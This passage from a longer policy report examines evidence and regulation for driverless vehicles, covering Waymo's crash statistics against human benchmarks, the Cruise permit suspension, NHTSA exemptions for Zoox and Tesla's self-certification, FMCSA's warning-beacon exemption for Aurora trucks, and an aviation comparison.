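Even cars safer than human drivers would often fail this test. A car twice as safe would have a 22% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death, and a car ten times as safe would have a 74% chance. A test that allows for some deaths requires far more miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that it would take 8.8 billion miles to estimate a death rate close to the human one to within 20%. A test with an 80% chance of detecting a 20% improvement on the human rate would take 11 billion miles, and detecting a 5% improvement would take 215 billion. Injuries are much more common, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show that a car matches the human rate of reported injuries.

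Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. They recommended other kinds of testing, pilot programmes, and regulations designed to change as evidence came in.

Fleets have since grown far beyond a hundred cars. Quartz (2026) reports that Waymo had covered over 220 million miles by March 2026, and Waymo puts the total at 271.3 million by June, all without a human driver in the car. At the pace between those dates, driving 275 million miles would take less than a year and a half. But Waymo drove nearly all of its miles after regulators had let it carry the public, so the record came too late to inform that decision, though it can inform decisions about expanding or restricting the service.

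### Waymo's crashes and the human benchmark

Waymo's researchers have published a series of comparisons with human drivers. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks*, covered 7.14 million miles, and a later paper covered 56.7 million. The company now updates the results on a public data hub. These are the totals for 271.3 million miles up to June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area:

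| Crashes involving | Waymo | Expected at the human rate | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| An airbag deploying in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| A serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |

The counts follow from the reductions Waymo publishes. The intervals reflect only chance variation in Waymo's own crashes and treat the human rate as exact, though it is also uncertain.

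The human rate comes from police reports and estimates of miles driven in the same counties, leaving out freeways. Waymo raises the injury rate to account for the about 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. It also gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense areas where everyone crashes more. The rate counts crashed vehicles per mile rather than crashes per mile. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but two crashed vehicles, or one per 100 miles. A fleet's record counts its own crashed vehicles over its own miles, so comparing it with human crashes per mile would make the fleet look about twice as bad as it is.

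Teoh and colleagues instead counted only crashes that a reasonable person would, or might, have reported to the police. Companies had to report even contacts that no human driver would mention, such as scraping the underside of the car on the way into a car park. The researchers read accounts of 736 crashes involving Level 4 cars from 2021 to 2024 and judged that 22% met their test. Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%. Its cars ran into the back of another vehicle only twice, 91% less often per mile than human drivers. The results for some other kinds of crash were inconclusive. For example, Waymo had three crashes with cyclists, too few to show whether it was better or worse than people. The company's larger data set included nine injury crashes involving cyclists, compared with 65 expected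 at the human rate.

In San Francisco, the two analyses give very different crash rates for human drivers. IIHS found 1.27 human-driven vehicles in police-reported injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo's benchmark is 6.71. Unreported crashes explain little of the gap, since correcting for them raises the IIHS figure only to about 1.9. In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the same correction makes the two benchmarks almost equal. Most of the remaining difference in San Francisco probably comes from geography, because IIHS averaged over the whole urban area and Waymo gave more weight to the streets it uses. Waymo's choice is reasonable, but against the corrected IIHS figure, the company's 90% reduction in San Francisco injury crashes would be about 64%.

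Insurance claims data don't depend on what people report to the police. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re found that over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers generally. Waymo's cars are newer than most and have better safety equipment, but the reductions were nearly as large, 86% and 90%, when compared with human drivers in recent models. The injury figures are based on only two claims against Waymo, so they are less precise than they look.

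### Whether deaths can be compared

Waymo says it has not yet driven enough miles to compare deaths, but a rough calculation suggests it is close. Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 human-driven vehicles in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. At that rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. If Waymo had been in none, drivers of ordinary human ability would have had about a 1 in 400 chance of doing so well by luck.

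But Waymo cars were in at least two fatal crashes in 2025. In San Francisco, a speeding car ran into vehicles waiting at a light, one of them an empty Waymo. In Tempe, Arizona, a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo and another car then struck him. If six fatal crashes were expected at the human rate, the chance of two or fewer would be about 6%, slightly above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Waymo cars also use slower streets than most drivers do, and the human rate of fatal crashes is likely to be lower there, so the evidence that Waymo is safer is somewhat weaker than this.

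Neither crash suggests that Waymo's software drove badly. Nor does a death in Dallas in August 2026, as described in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). That death happened after the period covered by Waymo's latest figures. Counting only the crashes that a robotaxi caused would exclude such cases, but somebody would then have to judge fault in human drivers' crashes too. Waymo counts every crash regardless of fault, which is simpler and leaves less room for favourable judgements.

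### Average drivers and careful ones

Streetsblog USA (2026) argues that the average human driver is far too low a bar, because the average includes people who are drunk, texting or half asleep. Jonathan Adkins, chief executive of GHSA, which represents state highway safety offices, complains that people expect automated cars to be flawless while accepting more than 36,000 road deaths a year from human driving. Waymo defends the human average as the right benchmark for measuring its effect on roads as they are now. It also cites a second RAND study, which found that waiting years for near-perfect cars would lead to more deaths than deploying cars moderately safer than human drivers early.

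Britain has chosen a stricter standard. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to publish safety principles aimed at making authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and the roads safer overall than they would be without such vehicles. The "careful and competent" standard resembles the criminal law test for careless driving, under which a court compares the defendant with a competent and careful driver. A court can apply that test to one bad overtaking manoeuvre, but the standard is much harder to turn into a crash rate, because nobody records how many miles careful drivers cover.

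Kalra and Paddock reported that alcohol was a factor in 41% of fatal crashes, distraction in 10% and fatigue in 2.5%, with some overlap. If excluding these drivers from the comparison halved the human rate of injury and minor crashes as well, Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes would become 64%, and the IIHS estimate would drop from 68% to 36%. On these assumptions, Waymo would still crash less often than careful drivers, but by a smaller margin.

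Waymo has tried a more direct comparison, using a computer model of a driver who is sober and looking at the hazard. In 2022 its researchers simulated fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, replacing the driver who had to react to someone else's mistake with either the model driver or Waymo's software. The model driver avoided 62.5% of the collisions and the software 75%. The software's advantage here is much smaller than its advantage over the average driver, and it comes from a simulation that Waymo designed.

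Both comparisons help mainly in deciding whether robotaxis should share the road with people, not whether they should be allowed to skip a particular rule. Waymo's most impressive result is at junctions, where its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, compared with 404 expected at the human rate. Stopping at red lights may account for much of that difference.

### Easy roads, updates and remote staff

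Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of crashes by human drivers. Without mileage for each kind of road, nobody can tell how much driving on slower roads improves Waymo's safety record. Analysts quoted by Quartz say the cars use only urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. None of its main cities gets much snow.

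The comparison also leaves out freeways. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, 2025) provides human benchmarks for them, but Waymo says it has too few freeway miles for a useful comparison. The DMV issued its order of November 2026 before Waymo had enough of those miles. Waymo responds to the general complaint about easy roads by saying that it compares its cars with people driving in the same places. That is fair, but it means that Waymo's claim should be limited to those places.

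Empty cars also bias the comparison. Nobody was in the car in 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes that IIHS counted, so fewer people could get hurt. Waymo points out that injuries to anyone outside the car still count and that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. Crashes that set off airbags are down by as much as crashes that cause injuries, so empty cars probably explain only a small part of the difference.

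Software updates are harder to deal with. Waymo pools the data from all its releases because splitting the miles would leave too few for firm conclusions, and it notes that recent miles make up most of the total. Both points are correct, but an average over many releases can hide a bad one. The release that caused the school-bus failures was on the road for about 13 weeks before Waymo finished correcting it, at roughly two million miles a week. If a release like that doubled the rate of serious crashes, the expected number over 26 million miles would rise from 0.3 to 0.6, and most likely nobody would notice. A doubling of all injury crashes, from about 17 to 35, would be noticeable. Crash statistics can therefore expose a release that causes many minor injuries, but Waymo and its regulators depend on testing before release to catch one that causes rare disasters.

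The safety record also depends partly on people. Waymo's cars can ask remote staff for help in unusual situations, as one did with the school bus in Austin. Waymo says an outside audit found that its remote assistance follows industry practice and that its cars still count as autonomous by industry definitions. For an authority weighing safety, whether the cars count as autonomous matters less than how the remote assistance is staffed. If Waymo answered requests more slowly, or gave each worker more cars to look after, its past record would be a weaker guide to future safety even if the software stayed the same.

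Waymo did the analysis itself, but journals have reviewed its methods, and it publishes the crash list, the mileage and the benchmark data, so outsiders can repeat the calculation. IIHS reached a similar conclusion by another method. Outsiders cannot independently check the mileage, however, because it comes only from Waymo. Teoh and colleagues want regulators to require every company to report its miles each month, by location and by whether a person was supervising.

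### What other companies disclose

Waymo publishes enough data for critics to dispute the benchmarks used to judge its safety. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that federal rules require companies to report crashes but not miles, and that only Waymo volunteers usable mileage figures. Teoh and colleagues identified 41 driverless Cruise crashes that a person would or might have reported to the police, but without usable mileage figures they could not say whether that number was high or low. They also counted ten reportable crashes for Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, but classed none of them as driverless.

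Tesla publishes regular figures on miles between crashes, but they mainly cover customers' cars with driver-assistance software switched on. A person at the wheel is supposed to correct the software's mistakes, so the figures measure the two together and are little help in judging how the software would do alone. Tesla began carrying robotaxi passengers in Austin in June 2025, at first with an employee on board to monitor the car. In the federal crash reports it filed that year, it withheld the descriptions of what had happened as confidential business information, so readers could learn that a Tesla robotaxi had hit something but usually not how.

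Tesla argued in a 2025 court case that details in the crash records for its driver-assistance systems should stay confidential because competitors could use them to judge how well each version of its software performed. That may well be true, but a regulator needs the same details for the same purpose, as does anyone checking a claim that the cars are safer than human drivers. A company can reasonably ask an authority to keep some data from its rivals, but its case for exemption from a safety rule is much weaker if it also withholds the evidence from the public that bears the risk.

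### How Cruise lost its permit

In spring 2023 Cruise also reported that, over its first million driverless miles, its cars had collided about half as often as human drivers in comparable conditions. In August the CPUC allowed it to charge fares throughout San Francisco at all hours. Within days, after one of its cars collided with a fire engine, Cruise agreed to the DMV's request to halve its fleet.

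On 2 October a human driver hit a woman who was crossing a San Francisco street and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car then began pulling out of traffic, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise staff met the DMV the next day. According to the DMV, the staff showed a video that ended with the first stop, and they did not mention the dragging, which the DMV learned about from another agency. Cruise said that it had played the whole video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to review the events, later found that staff had tried to play it in full but that a bad internet connection had probably interfered. Nobody from Cruise had pointed out the dragging aloud. The firm blamed poor judgement and a hostile attitude to regulators rather than a plan to deceive them.

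The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise halted driverless service nationwide two days later. In 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over incomplete crash reports. It also agreed to pay $500,000 to settle a criminal case, in which it admitted filing a false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

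The suspension cost Cruise far more than the fines did, so the threat of losing a permit can give a company a strong reason to be honest. But the DMV acted three weeks after the crash, and only because another agency told it what Cruise had left out. Britain's 2024 Act tries to deter such omissions by making it a crime for a company to withhold safety information or give false information about its vehicles. Authorities elsewhere could rely less on companies' accounts by requiring them to hand over complete recordings of every serious crash, without waiting for a meeting.

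### A federal driving test for software

In the United States, the federal government regulates vehicles and the states license drivers. That division is awkward when the driver is part of the vehicle. *“Driver-Out” Readiness* (Balk, 2026), a presentation, describes the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) as addressing both the design of the vehicle and the system that controls it. The agency's project for testing the driving itself is called ASCEND, also written A2SCEND. NHTSA describes a three-year, $5 million partnership with a consortium linked to SAE International, the engineering society that defined the levels of automation. The partnership aims to gather data for the first national performance standards for automated driving.

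IT之家's *美国无方向盘无踏板自动驾驶车辆联邦法规即将落地，特斯拉Cybercab合规路径将明确* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology site, reports that the tests will put cars through traffic scenarios, using large numbers of movable vehicles and pedestrian figures to imitate crowded streets. It also says NHTSA has already run pilot tests of junction scenarios at its own site with several companies, which the agency has not named.

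Scenario tests can supply evidence that mileage cannot. Testers can stage a rare hazard, such as a child stepping out from behind a lorry, instead of waiting millions of miles for one to occur. They can also repeat all the tests after a software update and learn within days whether the new release is worse. The results don't depend on the company's mileage or its descriptions of crashes.

Passing 100 independent scenarios would still show only, by the rule of three, that the car would fail fewer than about 3% of similar scenarios. Developers will also tune their software to any scenario they know about in advance, so NHTSA would have to keep some secret or vary them each time. The scenarios should include things no human examiner would test, such as what the car does after it has hit someone. NHTSA would also have to decide who runs the test. American manufacturers certify their own compliance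 with federal safety standards, so unless the agency departs from that practice, the companies will test their own cars.

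## Vehicle rules that assume a person on board

Several federal vehicle standards make sense only if somebody is driving. A car must have mirrors, wipers and a brake pedal. When a truck breaks down, its driver must get out and set up warning triangles. A red left-turn arrow exists because drivers misjudge gaps, but the people who wrote these vehicle rules simply assumed that someone would be driving. Even a driver who never made a mistake would need a brake pedal to stop the car.

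The authority has to find out what the pedal or the warning triangle was for and whether anything else now does that job, so evidence that software drives better than people is mostly irrelevant here. A mirror shows the driver what is behind her, so a car with no driver doesn't need one. A triangle warns other motorists, who need the warning whether or not anyone is in the cab.

### How a Part 555 exemption works

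Nobody may sell a new vehicle in the United States unless it meets the federal motor vehicle safety standards. The main way to get an exemption is through Part 555 of the federal transport regulations, which lets a manufacturer ask NHTSA for a temporary one on any of four grounds. The manufacturer can argue that complying would cause it financial hardship, that the exemption would help it develop a new safety feature or a low-emission vehicle, or that a standard prevents it from selling a vehicle that is at least as safe overall as one that complies. NHTSA publishes the application, takes public comments, and must also find that the exemption is in the public interest. Except in hardship cases, an exemption lasts up to two years and covers at most 2,500 vehicles in any 12 months, though the manufacturer can apply to renew it.

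Amazon's Zoox applied for an exemption on the ground of overall safety. Its vehicle has no steering wheel or pedals, and the passengers sit facing each other. NHTSA (2026) published the application in March and took comments until 10 April. It then granted an exemption from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028 (NHTSA, 2026). The exemption allows 2,500 vehicles a year, or 5,000 in all, according to Transport Topics' *Amazon’s Zoox gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis*. Reason's *The Trump administration just named a frontrunner in the robotaxi race* (2026) describes it as the first commercial exemption for a driverless car. Nuro received a Part 555 exemption in 2020, but for a slow delivery vehicle with no seats.

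NHTSA waived requirements in its standards on wipers, lamps, rear visibility, brakes, interior impacts, window glass and crash protection. The waivers are probably narrower than the standards' titles suggest. In its plans for rewriting the same standards, NHTSA connects the ones on interior impacts and crash protection with sun visors and warning labels.

### What Zoox had to show

According to Carrier Management (2026), NHTSA determined that Zoox's vehicle was as safe as an equivalent one that met the waived standards. The equivalent would be a Zoox with an unused pedal, mirrors and wipers, which is not a demanding comparison. If the vehicle stops as quickly without a pedal as with one, and its sensors cover the view a mirror would give, it should pass. NHTSA did not have to decide whether Zoox's software drives better than a person. Jonathan Morrison, who runs the agency, said that Zoox's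 systems exceeded the equivalent requirements, but that the agency still wanted to be sure the software would drive properly.

NHTSA addressed that worry by attaching conditions to the exemption. Zoox must report crashes and inappropriate stops on the road, may not sell the vehicles to the public, and must keep its remote operators in the United States. It also needs Operational Authorizations, which NHTSA can update and expand as the software matures. Morrison said NHTSA could withdraw the exemption if it saw major safety problems. If Zoox had fitted a pedal and mirrors, NHTSA would have had little control over how the vehicles drove, beyond the power to order a recall after something had gone wrong.

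These conditions matter because comparing equipment does not reveal bad driving. Shortly before the grant, Zoox recalled its software because of how its vehicles drove in heavy smoke, a fault that wipers and mirrors would not have prevented.

The comparison also leaves out one use of a steering wheel in a robotaxi. If a Waymo car stalls across a junction, a police officer can get in and drive it away. A Zoox has no steering wheel, so it has to move under its own control or wait for a tow truck. If a shared fault stranded hundreds of robotaxis at once, clearing them would take far longer without steering wheels. The reports of inappropriate stops should at least show how often single vehicles get stuck.

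### Tesla's own certificate

Tesla's Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals, but Tesla did not apply for an exemption. It instead certified that the car meets federal safety standards, and NHTSA questioned the company about that certification in September 2026. The obvious difficulty is the brake standard, which requires a foot control. Zoox needed an exemption from that standard.

Self-certification appeals to a company that wants to build cars in large numbers because it has no annual limit of 2,500 cars, expiry date, special reporting or public comment. But if NHTSA later decides that the cars do not comply, it can order a recall, and the company could not add a missing pedal with a software update.

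Zoox had also certified its own vehicles, and in 2022 NHTSA began investigating whether they met the standards, as Just Auto reports. NHTSA ended the investigation in August 2025, when it gave Zoox a different kind of exemption, for research and demonstrations. NHTSA called it the first for an American-built vehicle under that programme. In return, Zoox had to remove or cover its claims that the vehicles complied, and it could not charge fares, so paid rides had to wait for the Part 555 exemption. Vimal (2026) reported that paid rides would begin in Las Vegas in August 2026.

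If NHTSA now accepts Tesla's certificate, it will have to explain why Zoox needed an exemption from the brake standard and Tesla did not. There may be a good technical reason. If there isn't, other companies will learn that they are better off certifying their vehicles and defending that decision later than asking for an exemption first.

### Rewriting the standards

NHTSA also wants to change the standards so that they no longer assume a driver. *Blue-green lights could signal driverless operation under NHTSA proposal* (Garner-Bunch, 2026) describes changes that would remove unnecessary manual controls, including the brake pedal, and allow special lights to identify vehicles that are driving themselves. *NHTSA Proposes Cyan Lights For AVs, And Other Conveniently Tesla-Specific Changes* (Carter, 2026) calls the package convenient for Tesla, though it would also help Zoox. The package was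 still a proposal at the end of October 2026, so a company building cars without pedals that autumn still needed either an exemption or a convincing argument that its cars complied.

Rewriting is the cleaner solution for a rule that only assumes there is a driver. It treats every company the same, and NHTSA can drop the brake pedal requirement while still requiring the vehicle to stop within a set distance. But NHTSA expects that individual exemptions may then no longer be necessary, and the conditions attached to them would end too. The agency would lose Zoox's special reports and its Operational Authorizations just as the limit of 2,500 vehicles a year disappeared. The driving tests it is developing under ASCEND could replace those conditions, but that is a three-year project. If the standards change first, NHTSA could for a time have less control over driverless cars than it has now, with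 many more of them on the road.

### Triangles behind a stopped truck

Warning triangles are harder to replace than a brake pedal because they protect people outside the vehicle. When a truck stops on a highway or its shoulder for any reason other than traffic, the driver must switch on the hazard flashers and, within ten minutes, put out three reflective triangles or a set of flares. According to Land Line's *OOIDA pokes holes in driverless truck exemption request* (2026), one triangle goes about 10 feet from the truck on the side nearest the traffic, another about 100 feet behind it and another about 100 feet in front. If a bend, hill or other obstruction lies within 500 feet, the driver must place a triangle in that direction, between 100 and 500 feet from the truck. A car doing 65 miles per hour covers 100 feet in about one second and 500 feet in about five, so on a bend the triangle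 may give the car's driver the time needed to change lanes.

Drivers of stopped trucks must put out warning triangles, which a truck with no one on board cannot do. In an application that FMCSA (2023) published for comment, Waymo and Aurora, a developer of driverless trucks, asked for a five-year exemption from this rule. Their trucks would instead flash amber beacons mounted on the cab.

Beacons have some advantages over warning triangles. They can come on as soon as the truck stops, they don't blow over, and nobody has to walk along the shoulder to set them up. In a test Aurora ran beside a Texas interstate, about 55 vehicles went past each minute. At that rate, more than 500 would pass a stopped truck in the ten minutes a human driver has to put out triangles.

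A beacon mounted on a truck's cab cannot be moved back round a bend to warn drivers sooner, as a triangle can. With a standard 53-foot trailer, the beacon is also at least 150 feet farther than the rear triangle from a driver approaching from behind, although on a straight road its brightness and height can make up for that. A triangle also needs no power. An electrical fault, a fire or a rollover could disable both the truck and its beacons, which is a common-cause failure, but a triangle on the road would still work.

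### Why the FMCSA refused

FMCSA denied the request in its December 2024 decision, *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation*. The companies had relied on two studies from 2022. For Waymo, the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute had 48 people, half by day and half by night, drive around a test track and come upon a stopped truck in three places. Aurora parked a truck on the shoulder of Interstate 45 and used sensors to record how more than 7,000 passing vehicles reacted. It tested the beacons for eight minutes and then triangles for eight minutes on a straight stretch, on left and right bends, and beyond the crest of a hill, both by day and by night.

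Drivers reacted similarly to beacons and triangles, and the companies took this as proof that beacons were as safe. The FMCSA found the data too limited. Aurora had tested its beacons for only 64 minutes in total. Slightly more drivers responded to beacons than to triangles overall, but slightly fewer did in five of the eight conditions. On the test track in daylight, when the truck stood just after a curve, 9 of 12 drivers noticed it with beacons, compared with 12 of 12 with triangles.

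The agency overstated the result at the curve by calling it significantly worse. If three of those 24 drivers would have missed the truck with either device, chance would have put all three in the beacon group about 11% of the time. But the companies had the burden of proof, and a test with so few drivers could not show that the devices were equally good either. Even 12 successes out of 12 are compatible, by the rule of three, with a failure rate of more than 20%.

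More seriously, neither study included a truck with no warning device. A tractor-trailer with its hazard flashers on is hard to miss, so drivers may have been reacting to the truck itself. If so, beacons and triangles would appear equally effective even if neither did anything. A truck with no device would have been easy to add, and without that comparison the similar reactions are weak evidence that either device works.

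The FMCSA also objected that people had switched on the beacons in both studies, so nobody had shown that the software would do it. The agency had no evidence about bad weather, or about trailers tall enough to hide the lights. The companies also wanted every operator of Level 4 trucks in the country to be allowed to use "any configuration of similar effectiveness". The agency could not judge a device that nobody had defined, or readily check later whether a company was using it. It invited the companies to apply again with a better-defined device and a narrower request.

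### A year of waivers

Aurora instead sued the Department of Transportation and the FMCSA in January 2025, according to CDLLife's *Aurora granted exemption from reflective triangles for autonomous trucks*. That October, Aurora announced in *An Update on Warning Beacons* (2025) that it had received permission to use the beacons and would drop the case.

FMCSA's *Waiver of Warning Device Requirements* (2025) granted the permission on terms that addressed several of the agency's own objections. The terms specified the beacons' colour and brightness, set a minimum height of 100 inches, and required more than one power source. The trucks had to keep mainly to interstate highways and could not carry passengers or hazardous goods. Aurora had five days to report any crash that happened while the beacons were flashing or should have been, and had to send the agency mileage and performance data when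 the waiver ended. Other companies could join by certifying under penalty of perjury that they met the terms, as Kodiak, another developer of driverless trucks, did.

Waivers are meant for unique events, and hauling freight along an interstate every day is not really one, but the FMCSA committed from the start to reissuing this waiver if nothing went wrong. The last waiver, in FMCSA's *Waiver of Warning Device Requirements* (2026), ran until 9 October 2026, a year after the first began. In practice, Aurora got a year's relief through a procedure meant for three months. The FMCSA did not invite public comment until April 2026, when it published the company's application for a full exemption.

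### Ten hours of flashing beacons

Aurora's evidence for that application appears in FMCSA's *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2026). From October 2025 to January 2026, Aurora ran 34 trucks under the waiver for over 500,000 miles. It knew of no faults in the beacons, and nothing hit a truck while its beacons were on. Aurora also submitted the same two studies from 2022.

The trucks drove half a million miles, but the beacons work only when a truck is stopped. They were on for nearly ten hours in total, about one hour for every 50,000 miles. By the rule of three, ten hours without a crash show, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is below 0.3 an hour, or about one crash every three hours and 20 minutes. The record therefore rules out only beacons that would allow a crash every few hours or more often, which nobody would have proposed.

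Suppose that vehicles hit trucks marked with triangles once in every 10,000 hours the trucks stand at the roadside, a figure invented for illustration. If beacons doubled that rate, Aurora would still have had a 99.8% chance of no crashes in its ten hours of beacon use. Showing that beacons were no worse than triangles would take about 30,000 hours without a crash. Each of Aurora's trucks had its beacons on for about 18 minutes in three months. At that pace, the 200 trucks that Aurora expected to have by the end of 2026 would need more than 120 years to accumulate those hours. A fleet of 5,000 would need about five years, the full term of the exemption.

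The ten hours provide a little more evidence about whether the beacons come on when they should. If an average stop lasted 15 minutes, ten hours would be about 40 stops, and 40 successes in a row would put the failure rate below about 7.5%. A fair comparison would also require data on how often human drivers put out their triangles within ten minutes. Drivers must sometimes skip it, particularly at night in the rain, and a beacon that works 95% of the time might well be more reliable.

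### Whether the evidence changed or the policy

The FMCSA granted the exemption in October 2026, and it runs until 7 October 2031. Under the terms described in *U.S. Approves Beacons Instead of Triangles for Certain Level 4 Autonomous Trucks* (Cruz, 2026), the beacons must now come on within five minutes instead of ten, and operators must submit annual reports. Any company with equivalent trucks may join if it notifies the agency and meets the conditions. Cruz reports that the FMCSA concluded from Aurora's earlier studies and test data that the beacons, under the new requirements, would be at least as safe as triangles.

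The conditions answer some of the objections from 2024. The FMCSA has defined the device and can monitor its use, and a few months on the road showed that the software can switch the beacons on. But Aurora offered no new study of how other drivers react, and the agency had already found the old ones inadequate. It was still uncertain whether a light on the cab warns people as well as a triangle down the road, especially around a bend. The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association (OOIDA), which represents truckers, made this objection in its comments. OOIDA's magazine, Land Line, counted 364 comments, many from truck drivers who opposed the exemption.

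The agency also changed its view of the benefit of keeping people off the shoulder. In 2024 it gave that benefit no weight, because the companies wanted the exemption for trucks with no driver to protect, but in 2026 it emphasised it. Aurora's new request did cover automated trucks with a person on board, which gives the argument a little more force, but the company's business plan depends on trucks with nobody on board. The policy seems to have changed much more than the evidence between the two decisions. A new administration had taken office, and its transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, had made the growth of automated vehicles a priority.

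The exemption may still have been the right decision. Suppose the truck spends one hour stopped in every 50,000 miles. Keeping someone in the cab at $30 an hour to put out triangles would add about $25,000 over that distance. If a crash costs $10 million and happens once in 10,000 stopped hours with triangles, beacons that doubled the risk would add only $1,000 of expected harm in that hour. On these invented figures, the basic inequality favours the exemption by a wide margin. But the statute is stricter and requires an equivalent level of safety, so the agency had to find that the beacons were as good as triangles, which its evidence could not show.

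If beacons are as good as warning triangles, ordinary truckers should be able to use them too, since they now risk their lives on the shoulder. Aurora suggested extending the exemption to them. A union federation had argued in 2023 that the companies should have asked for a change to the rule itself. A rule change would have treated all trucks alike and given the agency a reason to commission the larger study that the question needs. Garner-Bunch (2026), in *FMCSA clears way for driverless trucks to replace warning triangles*, reports that developers welcomed the exemption and OOIDA questioned its safety.

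### Hours limits with nobody at the wheel

In the United States, a truck driver carrying goods may drive for at most 11 hours after 10 hours off duty, only within 14 hours of starting work, and must take a 30-minute break after eight hours of driving. Unlike the rules on the pedal and the triangle, these limits come from distrust of the driver. A driverless truck's software does not get tired, and nobody has to run trials to show that.

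The operator does not need an exemption either. The regulations define driving time as time spent at the driving controls of a truck in operation, and a truck with no one on board has nobody at the controls. In 2018 the Department of Transportation announced that its trucking rules would no longer assume that the driver was human or on board, but it has been slower to explain what that means for each rule. *What DOT's AV Strategy Means for Trucking* (Lockridge, 2026) describes a September 2026 strategy in which the department was still planning regulations for driverless trucks. Until those regulations are issued, the freedom from hours limits is a matter of interpretation. The beacon waiver required Aurora to follow "all other applicable" trucking regulations but did not list which ones apply to a truck with no driver.

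The triangle rule also imposes its duty on "the driver", yet the FMCSA never treated it as lapsing when the cab is empty. The rules' purposes explain why the FMCSA treats it differently from the hours limits. A stopped truck is just as dangerous to other motorists without a driver, but nobody can fall asleep at the wheel of an empty one. A person supervising the software from the controls can fall asleep, so her hours still count.

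At 60 miles per hour, a lone driver would need 45 hours for a 1,440-mile trip, including 24 hours of driving, two 10-hour rests and two half-hour breaks. A driverless truck could make the trip in little more than 24 hours. Companies can already get close to that by having two drivers take turns, but they have to pay both.

Hours limits also force trucks to stop, which gives the driver a chance to notice a soft tyre or a loose strap. Other rules require some of these checks directly. For most loads that the driver can inspect, she must re-examine the cargo every three hours or 150 miles, or when her duty status changes, whichever comes first. Like the triangle rule, this one assumes a person is on board, but the cargo still needs checking when nobody is. The Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance, an association of truck inspectors and industry members, has designed a more thorough inspection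 for driverless trucks before they set off. It should catch most faults that exist at the depot, but not a strap that works loose 400 miles later.

### The people who can still get tired

Driverless trucks still depend on people, and the limits on driving hours mostly do not cover those people. A remote assistant who responds to the software's requests for help is not at the driving controls, so she could be doing this in the eleventh hour of a night shift. In Austin, a Waymo worker wrongly told a car that it was not facing an active school bus, which shows how much can depend on one answer. There is no evidence that this worker was tired, but a tired person would be more likely to make the same mistake. A tired assistant could also repeat the mistake with many vehicles in one shift, whereas a tired driver endangers only the people around one truck.

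In 2023 the FMCSA asked the public how far hours limits, drug tests and medical standards should apply to remote assistants who do not take over the driving. A person who steers a truck remotely is much closer to an ordinary driver, and the case for limiting her hours is the same. This distinction gives companies a reason to label as much remote work as they can "assistance". A regulator could limit the hours of anyone whose instruction can make a truck move, which would avoid arguments over job titles.

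Mechanics have never been subject to the drivers' hours limits, but their mistakes may matter more when trucks run without drivers. A truck that drives 20 hours a day at 60 miles per hour covers 1,200 miles, compared with 660 for a lone driver who uses all 11 hours allowed. It needs servicing nearly twice as often, and the operator has a strong reason to get it back on the road overnight. If a tired mechanic leaves a wheel nut loose, no driver will be there to feel the wobble. Trucks fitted with the right sensors can detect some faults, such as falling tyre pressure or an overheating brake.

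## Relief from rules in aviation: twin-engine ocean flights and the Boeing 737 MAX

The FMCSA let driverless trucks replace warning triangles with beacons after ten hours of use on the road. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, has relaxed one rule on far better evidence and another largely on the manufacturer's word. From 1985 it let twin-engine airliners fly progressively further from an airport as their engines proved reliable. Later it let pilots move to Boeing's new 737 MAX without simulator training, because Boeing maintained that the aircraft would handle like the old 737. The twin-engine case concerns engines rather than human judgement, but its method is relevant here. The FAA came to set a maximum failure rate, measured the actual rate, and kept measuring after it relaxed the rule.

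### Why twins had to stay near an airport

A 1953 American rule kept airliners with two or three engines within 60 minutes of an airport, measured at their speed with one engine stopped. The rule made sense for the piston engines of the time. *Engines Turn or Passengers Swim* (DeSantis, 2013), a legal history of the rule, reports that in 1952 they failed about once in 4,000 hours, and that two failed together about once in 8 million hours. The second figure follows from the first. In any given hour, the chance that one of two engines fails is 2/4,000, and the chance that the other fails within the next hour, before the aircraft can land, is 1/4,000. Multiplying these gives one in 8 million. A fleet of 200 aircraft, each flying 2,500 hours a year, would have one such double failure every 16 years on average.

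Jet engines were much more reliable, and in 1964 the FAA exempted three-engine aircraft from the rule. By the early 1980s, twins such as Boeing's 767 could cross the Atlantic too, and with less fuel, but the rule still forced them to take detours. A 767 that TWA flew from Boston to Paris in February 1985 burned 7,000 pounds less fuel per hour than the three-engine aircraft that usually flew the route.

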